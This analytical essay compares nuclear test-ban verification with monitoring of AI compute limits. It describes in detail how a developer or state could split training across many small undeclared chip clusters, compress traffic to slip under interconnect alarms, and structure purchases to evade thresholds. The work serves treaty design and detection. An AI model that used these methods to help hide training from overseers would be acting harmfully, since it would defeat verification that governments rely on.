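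The US government has not said how it arrived at the date, and the strength of the seismic evidence depends heavily on the answer. If its agencies already knew from another source that China planned a test that afternoon, a weak, explosion-like signal at the right time would be strong confirmation. If they searched years of recordings for suspicious signals, finding one would be much less surprising, since Kitov's search produced 12 weak candidates in the region on that day alone.

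Rombach also counts it against China that Beijing has offered no convincing counterarguments and declined an earlier American invitation to observe the Nevada test site. A government would be expected to issue a flat denial whether or not it had conducted a test, so the denial is weak evidence. Recordings from stations inside Xinjiang would be far more useful, because they could pinpoint the event's location and show whether the P-waves were strong in every direction.

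Osugi noted that by March 2026 nobody had announced finding radioactive traces of a test. This is only weak evidence that China did not conduct one, because such a small explosion might not leave detectable traces.

### What the treaty's unused tools could have done

Osugi writes that if the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for clarification, directly or through the CTBTO, and then requested an on-site inspection. He also suggests that China might have prevented the suspicion by giving notice of large chemical explosions, as the treaty encourages. Such notice would probably not have helped, because the voluntary notices cover explosions of 300 tons or more, and a chemical blast of about 5 tons could have produced this signal.

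An inspection would have been more useful, but the inspectors would first have needed to know where to look. The treaty would let them search 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 36 km across. The CTBTO's two points are farther apart than that, and the test site is farther away still.

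## Splitting AI training below monitoring thresholds

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Until recently, nearly all of them had to be at one site, which made the largest training runs hard to hide. Since 2023, researchers have published methods for training a single model at many small sites over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run published by spring 2026, which used about half the computation that one draft treaty would prohibit. A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that much larger runs are possible but would waste a large part of their computation.

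### What an outside monitor can observe

The biggest AI data centres are among the world's most conspicuous building projects. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as Seattle's population, more land than 450 soccer fields, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Future sites may be larger. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

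Small sites are much harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It measures sites in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 H100s hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

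Electricity use helps explain these estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. A 6-megawatt building would not stand out, because about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts and more than 80 percent of the industry's electricity goes to work other than AI. At the same rate, 16 H100s need about 20 kilowatts, as much as 18 homes. Cooling equipment could also be a clue because some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would expose a site that a government wanted to hide.

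Chips are easier to trace than the buildings that house them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print them. A monitor with access to those companies could count chips as they leave the factory and ask where they went. Buyers also sometimes disclose their purchases. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. The study also notes that cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the size of the customer's training run.

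None of this evidence shows training directly. A building full of AI chips may be training a new model or answering questions with an old one, and power use alone is a poor way to tell the difference. A monitor can also roughly estimate the size of a training run by testing the finished model, because performance tends to improve predictably with computation. But this works only after training has finished, and only if the monitor can test the model.

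### Why training has needed fast links

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. The simplest way to split this work is to give each group of chips its own copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups then combine their changes so that all the copies stay identical. At every step, each group therefore has to send and receive about as much data as the model contains.

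Over a home internet connection this would be hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, which took about 235,000 steps to train. With 32 bits per parameter and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging the changes from one step would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days,

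and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Data centres use connections that are thousands of times faster.

A large model also doesn't fit on one chip. At 32 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 2,700 gigabytes (GB), while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Dozens of chips therefore have to hold parts of the same copy and pass intermediate results to each other within every step. Adding chips increases the data that has to move each second, which becomes a problem even in the best data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, for this reason, runs lasting up to three months become inefficient above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

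### Limits on operations, chips and memory

Compute thresholds can apply to a whole training run or to the equipment at one site. The European Union's AI Act counts the total operations in a run, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. MIRI's much stricter draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

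A developer can work out the total from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. For a standard language model there is also a simple approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Splitting a run among several sites doesn't reduce the total, so the developer has the same obligations under the AI Act whether it uses one site or fifty. The difficulty for a regulator is that nobody outside can observe the total, and both methods depend on information from the developer or its suppliers.

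A limit on the number of chips gives inspectors something physical to look for. MIRI's draft would require any cluster faster than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues chose it to fit the draft's limits on training runs, which would be monitored from 10²² FLOP and banned from 10²⁴. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half its maximum speed, a single undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban, which is impractically long.

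Several groups of chips working together could reach the banned level of training much sooner. The draft agreement covers this by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or "networked to perform workloads together", so split training on undeclared chips would break the agreement. But an inspector who found one of the groups would see a set of chips small enough to be legal, and the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

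*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, an article MIRI published in April 2026, explains why MIRI added a limit on memory. A cluster must now also be declared if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The original limit covered only speed, and a group of older chips can match the speed of 16 H100s while having three times their memory. In the simplest kind of split training, every group has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a group with more memory can train a larger model, and larger models lose less from being split.

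### How infrequent synchronisation reduces traffic

The main technique for training over slow connections is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the text for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, and all begin the next round from the same updated model. In the original experiments, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut traffic by a factor of 500.

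Sites can also send less data in each exchange. Most parameters change very little in a round, so the software sends only the largest changes, in rounded form, and carries the rest over to later rounds. In the Covenant-72B run, this cut each message from about 290 GB to 2 GB, a factor of more than 146. The sites also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, so the two measures together reduced traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

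The main cost is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in search of the lowest point. If two copies descend parallel valleys, their average may lie on the ridge between them. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites, which is about 4.4 such increases, would need

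1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

times as much computation as a single site to produce an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation, since nobody has published a run with anything like that many copies.

Unreliable equipment is becoming less of an obstacle. In basic DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version in which each group of chips works at its own pace. This version performed about as well as standard training, even with frequent simulated hardware failures.

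### What the published runs achieved

The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained conventionally in data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25 percent. The computation figures come from the approximation above.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Where it was trained | Computation | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
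| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | internet, up to 14 sites | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | internet | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | internet | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.6 |

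Covenant-72B was a large advance on the earlier internet-trained models. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part in the training, and participants could join or leave at any time. Judging from the published batch size and number of steps, no more than about 25 participants contributed at once, on average. The chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, compared with about 84 percent for INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model whose training alternated between 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of communication.

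It is harder to say how much quality Covenant-72B lost because its training was split. It did slightly better than the two conventional models on MMLU but worse on some other tests. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6, compared with 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues think differences in training text explain most of the gap. But better text could equally have offset a loss from splitting, especially in the comparison with Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The results show that split training can produce a good model for the amount of computation used, but they don't establish that splitting leaves quality unchanged.

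Neither INTELLECT-1 nor Covenant-72B shows that a training run split across clusters within MIRI's limits can exceed its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. INTELLECT-1's sites had eight H100s each, half the cluster limit, and the run used six times the computation at which the draft would require approval, but it was still far below the ban. Covenant-72B came within about a factor of two of the ban, but its sites were larger. By Rahman's figures for closely related chips, each participant's eight B200s were as fast as about 18 H100s and had roughly 1,500 GB of memory, which would have exceeded both of MIRI's limits on clusters.

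In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought the techniques could scale that far but doubted that the groups behind these runs could gather enough chips this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expresses more concern about the trend and warns that outsiders could, within a decade, lose the ability to detect leading training runs by physical means.

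### Open and concealed runs

Large companies already split training across sites openly. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centre buildings, and Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Companies usually do this to draw electricity from several places when no single place can supply enough for a run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

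Such a run would be easy to monitor. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, about 50 times as much as the 5,000-chip site that Scher and Thiergart thought a government could hide. Governments may even encourage this kind of splitting. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) recommends that Europe prepare to link its data centres, which had the capacity of about 123,000 H100s at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Covenant-72B's organisers also worked openly, coordinating its training on a public blockchain and publishing the model.

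A concealed run would have to rely on small groups of chips and ordinary connections, and its operator would have to obtain the chips without attracting attention. The operator might instead rent chips from several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring", which recalls the practice of dividing bank transactions to stay below reporting limits. All the published runs were conducted openly, so estimates of what a concealed run could achieve depend on calculation, much as estimates for decoupled nuclear tests in hard rock do.

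### How many groups a large run would need

A monitor can make a first estimate from the speed of the chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at most in 16-bit arithmetic, and training typically makes use of about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A group of 16 therefore achieves

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the group completes about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. After 18 days, it would pass the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. If splitting caused no losses, a 100-day run would need about 18 groups to reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, 180 to reach the EU threshold at 10²⁵, and 1,800 to reach 10²⁶.

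Rahman arrives at only 34 groups for 10²⁵ FLOP, despite allowing for heavy losses. The difference comes from two assumptions that favour the evader:

- The run may last up to 740 days instead of 100, which reduces 180 groups to about 24.
- The chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, so 24 groups become 12.

Splitting the training leaves only 37 percent of the evader's computation effective, which raises the number again, to about 33.

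### Rahman's feasibility estimate

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built the simulator to test whether a well-funded developer could get around the cluster limit in the institute's own draft. Each group could be no faster than 16 H100s and had an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. The simulator searched for the cheapest network that would reach a given amount of computation after losses from splitting.

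| Target | Groups | Computation left after splitting losses | Equivalent run at one site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban in MIRI's draft) | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $3.8 billion |

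Drift between copies of the model causes most of the loss from splitting. Training for many steps between exchanges adds a loss of 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the messages adds about 1 percent. The largest network loses less than the one with 625 groups, partly because each pair of its groups shares one copy of the model.

The fourth column shows how much computation a well-planned run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model. This accounts for another inefficiency. A small group can hold only a small model, so the network has to train that model on far more text than would be ideal, and each additional token improves it less. On this measure, large networks gain little from their size. Going from 625 groups to 4,706 multiplies the hardware cost by almost nine but less than doubles the equivalent computation.

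Rahman thinks this adjustment is too harsh for moderate cases, because companies often train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. That argument hardly applies to the largest network, which would use 51 times the ideal amount of text for its model. Rahman also concludes that split training could match current frontier models. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the best network is equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one site, about a third of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

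The AI Act, however, counts all computation used for training, including any that splitting wastes. The 34 groups would actually perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so only 12 or 13 groups could cross the EU threshold in 740 days, though with a worse model. A developer could therefore break the rule without gaining the capability it is meant to control.

The 740-day time limit is the most questionable assumption for existing laws. Very long runs normally make little sense, because a developer who waits for better chips and methods can start later and still finish first. Rahman calculates that at present rates of progress, this limits a sensible run to about four and a half months. The 740-day limit assumes that a treaty like MIRI's has slowed progress considerably, but the AI Act and SB 53 apply today, without such a slowdown. With only four and a half months, the network for 10²⁵ FLOP would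 need more than 180 groups and $160 million of hardware, before counting the extra losses that come with more groups.

Rahman argues that a six-month limit would still leave the networks far above the relevant thresholds. If the threshold is MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, this holds for the larger networks but not for the cheapest one for each target, which needs all 740 days to reach its target and would complete about a quarter of the work in six months.

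The groups in the $31 million network each have 2,304 GB of memory, which exceeds MIRI's limit, so the revised draft would require their owner to declare them. Rahman estimates that staying under the limit would reduce the largest model a group can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would then need about five times as many groups to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would rise by roughly 50 percent. MIRI had written a month earlier that the cost would nearly double. By either estimate, a concealed run would cost more but remain possible.

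The hardware cost also depends on connection speed. For 10²⁵ FLOP, it falls to $13 million at 1 gigabit per second and rises to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. At the 100 megabits per second assumed in the table, split training costs about three times as much as training at one site. The extra cost would deter a company choosing between two lawful options, but perhaps not a government determined to evade a treaty.

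The estimates become less reliable as the networks grow. Rahman derived the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to thousands of groups. Covenant-72B supports the simulator's estimates at 72 billion parameters, but not for hundreds of groups. More pessimistic assumptions about sharing a model between groups would lower the estimated equivalent computation of a 2,000-group network by 49 percent. The largest runs would also need tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than developers have so far collected from the open web.

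Rahman estimates a larger loss from drift between copies than Epoch AI does. For a network of 101 groups, Rahman's simulator divides the useful computation by 3.9, while Epoch AI's rule divides it by about 2.5. Both estimates draw on the same experiments, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

The evidence that small groups of chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strong. By Scher and colleagues' figures, one group of 16 H100s would reach that limit in two years. Two groups could reach it sooner, and INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 sites in 2024. The estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP requires more extrapolation because it depends on a network hundreds of times larger than any that researchers have tested.

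## Detecting split training, and how far the nuclear comparison holds

A monitor looking for a split training run has no equivalent of a seismic station, so researchers have proposed tracing chips and money, encouraging insiders to talk, inspecting buildings and limiting the equipment that owners may leave undeclared. The table's last column gives Rahman's ratings of how well some of these would work against private organisations and against states. The ratings are judgements, because no concealed run is publicly known.

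| Countermeasure | What it could reveal | Access it needs | Use so far | Against private groups / states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | missing or misplaced chips | makers' and owners' records, new chip features | proposed for AI | high / medium |
| Financial records | large or disguised purchases | records of banks and suppliers | routine against money laundering | not rated |
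| Whistleblowers | the purpose of a site | none at the site, but rewards and legal protection | routine in finance | high / low |
| Short-notice inspections | chips and software at a suspected site | the right to enter | nuclear treaties | medium / medium |
| Memory limit | undeclared groups above the limit | a way of finding the group first | in MIRI's draft treaty | medium / medium |
| Limit on links between chips | training on declared chips | equipment inside the data centre | small prototypes | not rated |

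Rahman also rejects capping internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic. A cap would make split training far more expensive, but it would burden everyone, and an evader with hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at each site could easily pay for a better connection. Monitoring traffic would achieve very little. A group of chips needs less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American connection offers 57 for uploads and 310 for downloads. The traffic would also be encrypted, and the operator could vary its timing or route it through other servers without slowing the training.

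### Tracing chips and money

A register would record who owns each AI chip and every time one is sold or taken out of use. It is more useful when a run is split, because the losses from splitting force an evader to obtain more chips than a single site would need. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start a register immediately if they agreed to let inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

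The register would have to be very complete. Meta alone announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If a register missed 4 percent of that one purchase, the missing 14,000 chips could perform

14,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in 100 days, before any losses from splitting. Reaching the ban in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, would take only about 290 chips in the same time, fewer than one in a thousand of those in Meta's purchase. MIRI expects governments to locate a very large percentage of existing chips when an agreement starts. That could rule out the biggest hidden runs, but probably not runs just above MIRI's own limit.

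Chips could also help to confirm where they are. Servers at known places would send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. But anyone who extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies can fake its location. Current chips lack this feature, and Rahman expects them to lack it for as long as they remain in use. An evader could combine them with newer ones, since split training can use several types of chip in one run. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful. They thought engineers could design and test a separate security processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips.

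Financial records are most useful against private buyers. Rahman estimates that a hidden training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need $441 million of hardware. A company that spends that much leaves invoices, loans and bank transfers, and investigators already know how to recognise payments split to avoid reporting rules. But the hardware to reach 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.6 million, an ordinary business purchase, and a state can buy through agencies whose accounts no outsider sees.

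Purchase records can still expose a false explanation afterwards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006 and later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the agency eventually judged to be a secret reactor. The records helped the agency reach that conclusion, but only years after the bombing.

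### Insiders and inspectors

Splitting a training run across many buildings takes more people than keeping it in one data centre, and any of them could report it. Rahman recommends a programme modelled on the American financial regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. By May 2026 the US Senate had passed a bill to create a similar programme for illegal chip exports. Such a programme needs no new technology, but it would be much less effective against a foreign government that could punish an informant's family or staff the sites with soldiers.

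MIRI's case for relying on whistleblowers is based on tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Rahman's simulations involve far fewer. The cheapest network for 10²⁵ FLOP has 34 groups of chips, or perhaps 170 under the memory limit, and the network for 10²⁶ FLOP has 4,706. A small, trusted team could probably maintain 34 sites.

The number of sites still matters a great deal. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of discovery during the run, independently of the others. The chance that none is discovered is

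0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50 for 34 sites, and 0.98¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03 for 170.

The 2 percent figure is illustrative, and the risks would not be independent, because the sites would share suppliers, software and staff. But the calculation shows why a rule that forces an evader to use more sites can be valuable even if nobody detects a breach of the rule itself.

Finding a site does not prove what it is for, and sixteen chips in a rented room may be legal. Inspectors would need to examine the software, stored data or connections to find the rest of the network, and MIRI accepts that an operator could obscure the connections. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo can continue training after losing some of its groups of chips, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

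Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out under New START, their last nuclear arms treaty. That precedent is limited because, according to Baker, the inspectors visited only declared facilities, and the two countries relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones. A closer parallel is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to almost any location in a country. States accepted it only after a serious failure, in which Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting.

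### Limits on memory and on links

MIRI's memory limit would force an evader to use more and smaller groups, but it would not expose a hidden one. Some of the networks in Rahman's simulations already meet the limit. The two-group network for 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest network, for 10²⁶ FLOP, both use groups of 16 H100s, and each group has exactly the permitted 1,280 GB of memory.

Rahman expects the limit to cause little trouble for legitimate users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. The limit will cause more trouble as chips improve. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s already exceeds it, so its owner would have to declare even a single machine.

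Limits on the links between chips address a different problem. A company may declare all its chips, say that it uses them only for inference (running existing models), and secretly train a new model. Each group of chips can run inference without communicating with the others, but groups that train a model together have to exchange updates. A monitor could therefore allow fast connections within each group and only very slow ones between groups.

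In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small prototype under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher. A 100-gigabit connection joined two servers, each with two of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Monitoring software on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds while the servers ran different tasks.

| Task | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
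| Generating text | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Conventional training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo training, one exchange every 500 steps | almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second. It separated every inference task from every training task, except during the first few minutes of inference, when the model was being copied onto the chips. DiLoCo cut the total traffic of a training run from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 GB, but its traffic spikes still stood out. A second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, was meant to catch traffic that fell between the 15-second samples.

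The DiLoCo test was easy because Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not compress the messages. The Covenant-72B run compressed its messages by a factor of 146, which would reduce 100 GB to about 0.7 GB. An evader could spread that out to stay below both alarms.

Larger models are harder to hide in this way. A model with 671 billion parameters has updates of about 1,340 GB, or 9.2 GB after compression by a factor of 146. Under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending the compressed update takes about two and a half hours. If each training step takes 10 seconds, a group that exchanges updates every 500 steps would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges, so the limit would slow training roughly threefold. With an exchange every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, the slowdown would be about thirtyfold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training about a hundredfold. Judging by these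 rough figures, a good split-training method could keep the slowdown well below that, though no published run has combined this much compression with exchanges as rare as every 500 steps.

The limit may also be too strict for ordinary commercial use. Image generation came close to it at only one request every two seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that 72 modern chips generating text would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, which exceeds the limit. A practical limit would have to depend on the number of chips in the group and the type of work.

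Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the prototype was unrealistic. It used four chips and small models, while commercial systems often use dozens of chips for one copy of a model. The monitoring software ran on the machines it was monitoring, so their owner could have falsified the results, and it covered only the main network connections. They also left out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks. This stage consists largely of inference, so it may produce little traffic between groups. The prototype shows that the basic measurement works, but it cannot find undeclared chips and gives little idea of how the limit would perform against a determined cheat.

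More ambitious systems also depend on access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways to check declared computing, from security features in the chips to whistleblowers, and concludes that they still need considerable research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after five years of serious work. They assume that split training will become nearly as efficient as ordinary training, so their proposals would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

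### Burdens that both evaders share

Baker directly compared nuclear and AI verification. In both fields, monitors have to police equipment that also has legitimate uses, protect commercial and military secrets, and guard against states with the resources for elaborate deception. Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, most of the difficulties of checking large AI training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties had overcome. But Baker wrote in April 2023, months before DiLoCo appeared, and considered agreements covering thousands of specialised chips. The more specific parallels between decoupling and split training are inferences from the evidence on each.

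Cavity decoupling and split training both become less attractive as the hidden activity grows. Decoupling is impractical above about 10 kt because the cavity would have to be too large. In Rahman's simulations of split training, going from 34 groups to 625 multiplies the hardware cost by 14, but the run is then equivalent to slightly less than twice as much computation at a single site. Nobody has identified a firm ceiling for split training, however, and a rich state might pay the steeply rising costs.

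Both evaders also depend on the silence of many people. A test needs miners, engineers and weapons scientists, but a government can keep most of them at one guarded site. A training network may have hundreds of sites, each with neighbours, electricity bills and deliveries. But a technician who repairs 16 chips need not know what they are computing, whereas a large underground cavity is difficult to build without anyone asking why.

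Monitors have more time to catch split AI training than a nuclear test. An underground explosion is over almost at once, so seismic detection always comes too late to prevent it. A training run can last for months, and Rahman points out that the risk of discovery grows with its length. Inspectors who find a network halfway through a run might still be able to stop the training.

### What a remote signal provides

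The most important difference is that an explosion unavoidably sends out seismic waves, while split training has no such unavoidable signal. A cavity can weaken the waves but not eliminate them, and they cross borders whether or not the testing state cooperates. A large data centre is visible because of its size, power use and heat, but splitting the run removes those clues. Harack and colleagues conclude that methods a state can use alone, such as satellite images and espionage, can show the broad outline of another country's computing but not the details of what it computes.

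When seismic stations record nothing, as at Novaya Zemlya in September 1999, monitors can still calculate the largest explosion they could have missed. They cannot calculate a similar limit for AI training from low internet traffic. The closest equivalent is a calculation based on the number of chips they cannot account for, which is only as accurate as the chip register.

Old seismic recordings have also revealed tests at Semipalatinsk that monitors missed at the time. A training run leaves no seismic record to search later, but invoices, shipping records and the trained model may survive.

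*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. This contrast holds for a model's behaviour but less well for the equipment. Inspectors can count chips, and Baker notes that the chip supply chain is far more concentrated than the one for uranium. A monitor with access to a few companies could learn where most new chips went.

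In this respect, split training resembles a secret uranium enrichment plant more than a secret nuclear test. The IAEA's original agreements concentrated on declared facilities, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones without the agency noticing. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA later investigated undeclared facilities. In three, the investigations began mainly with tips from national intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after its defeat in the Gulf War.

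Even enrichment plants scatter tiny particles of uranium, which inspectors can collect by wiping a cloth over a surface. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. An operator who deleted the software before inspectors arrived might leave behind only legal chips.

The IMS is useful even though the test-ban treaty is not in force, because its stations can detect tests from outside the tester's territory. Monitoring AI training requires access, so if an AI agreement stalled in the same way, monitors would have little to rely on except national intelligence and whatever the chip companies agreed to disclose.

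### Computation adds up, but yield does not

A state can use decoupling to disguise a single nuclear explosion, but it can't replace a 1 kt test with ten tests of 100 tons, because designers have to test a 1 kt weapon at or near its full yield to see how it performs. An AI developer can divide computation among sites and spread it over time, and still train one model. A limit on individual groups of chips is therefore much weaker than a limit on individual explosions, even when both are set low.

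For the same reason, a nuclear monitor can concentrate on the largest event that might escape detection, while an AI monitor has to consider the sum of everything that escapes. A thousand undeclared groups could together exceed the limit many times over, even if inspectors correctly judged each one harmless on its own.

### Who gets to practise

A state that planned a decoupled test today would have little experimental data besides the results of Sterling and the 1976 Azgir explosion. Another nuclear experiment would break the ban and might itself be detected. States can lawfully practise with chemical explosives, as the United States did in Nevada in September 2026, but the results do not carry over reliably to nuclear explosions. The tester would probably not know how well the cavity worked until the real test.

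Split training is much easier to practise than secret nuclear testing. Companies and volunteers have already trained models this way in public, and Google publishes improvements to the method because they also help with ordinary problems such as broken chips. An evader can copy these techniques, try them on small models and measure the losses before attempting anything illegal. MIRI's draft would not require approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, so an evader could carry out many trials without seeking permission. Concealment is harder to practise, because an operator whose trial runs nobody is looking for learns little about how well foreign intelligence agencies could detect a secret one.

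Monitors benefit from open research too. Rahman based the simulator on published experiments and released its code, so a government can test a proposed limit before adopting it. By contrast, there is so little public evidence on decoupling that seismologists still disagree about basic values for hard rock.

### Fixed limits and better algorithms

Since 1958 the yield that a tester could hope to hide has fallen as monitoring has improved. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, favours the evader more over time, because better training methods get more capability from the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) combined many tests of AI models into a single scale. It used that scale to estimate this gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, higher than the threefold that Rahman takes from earlier work.

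This table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The slowest rate is Rahman's assumption for a world where a strict treaty restricts AI research.

| Annual gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
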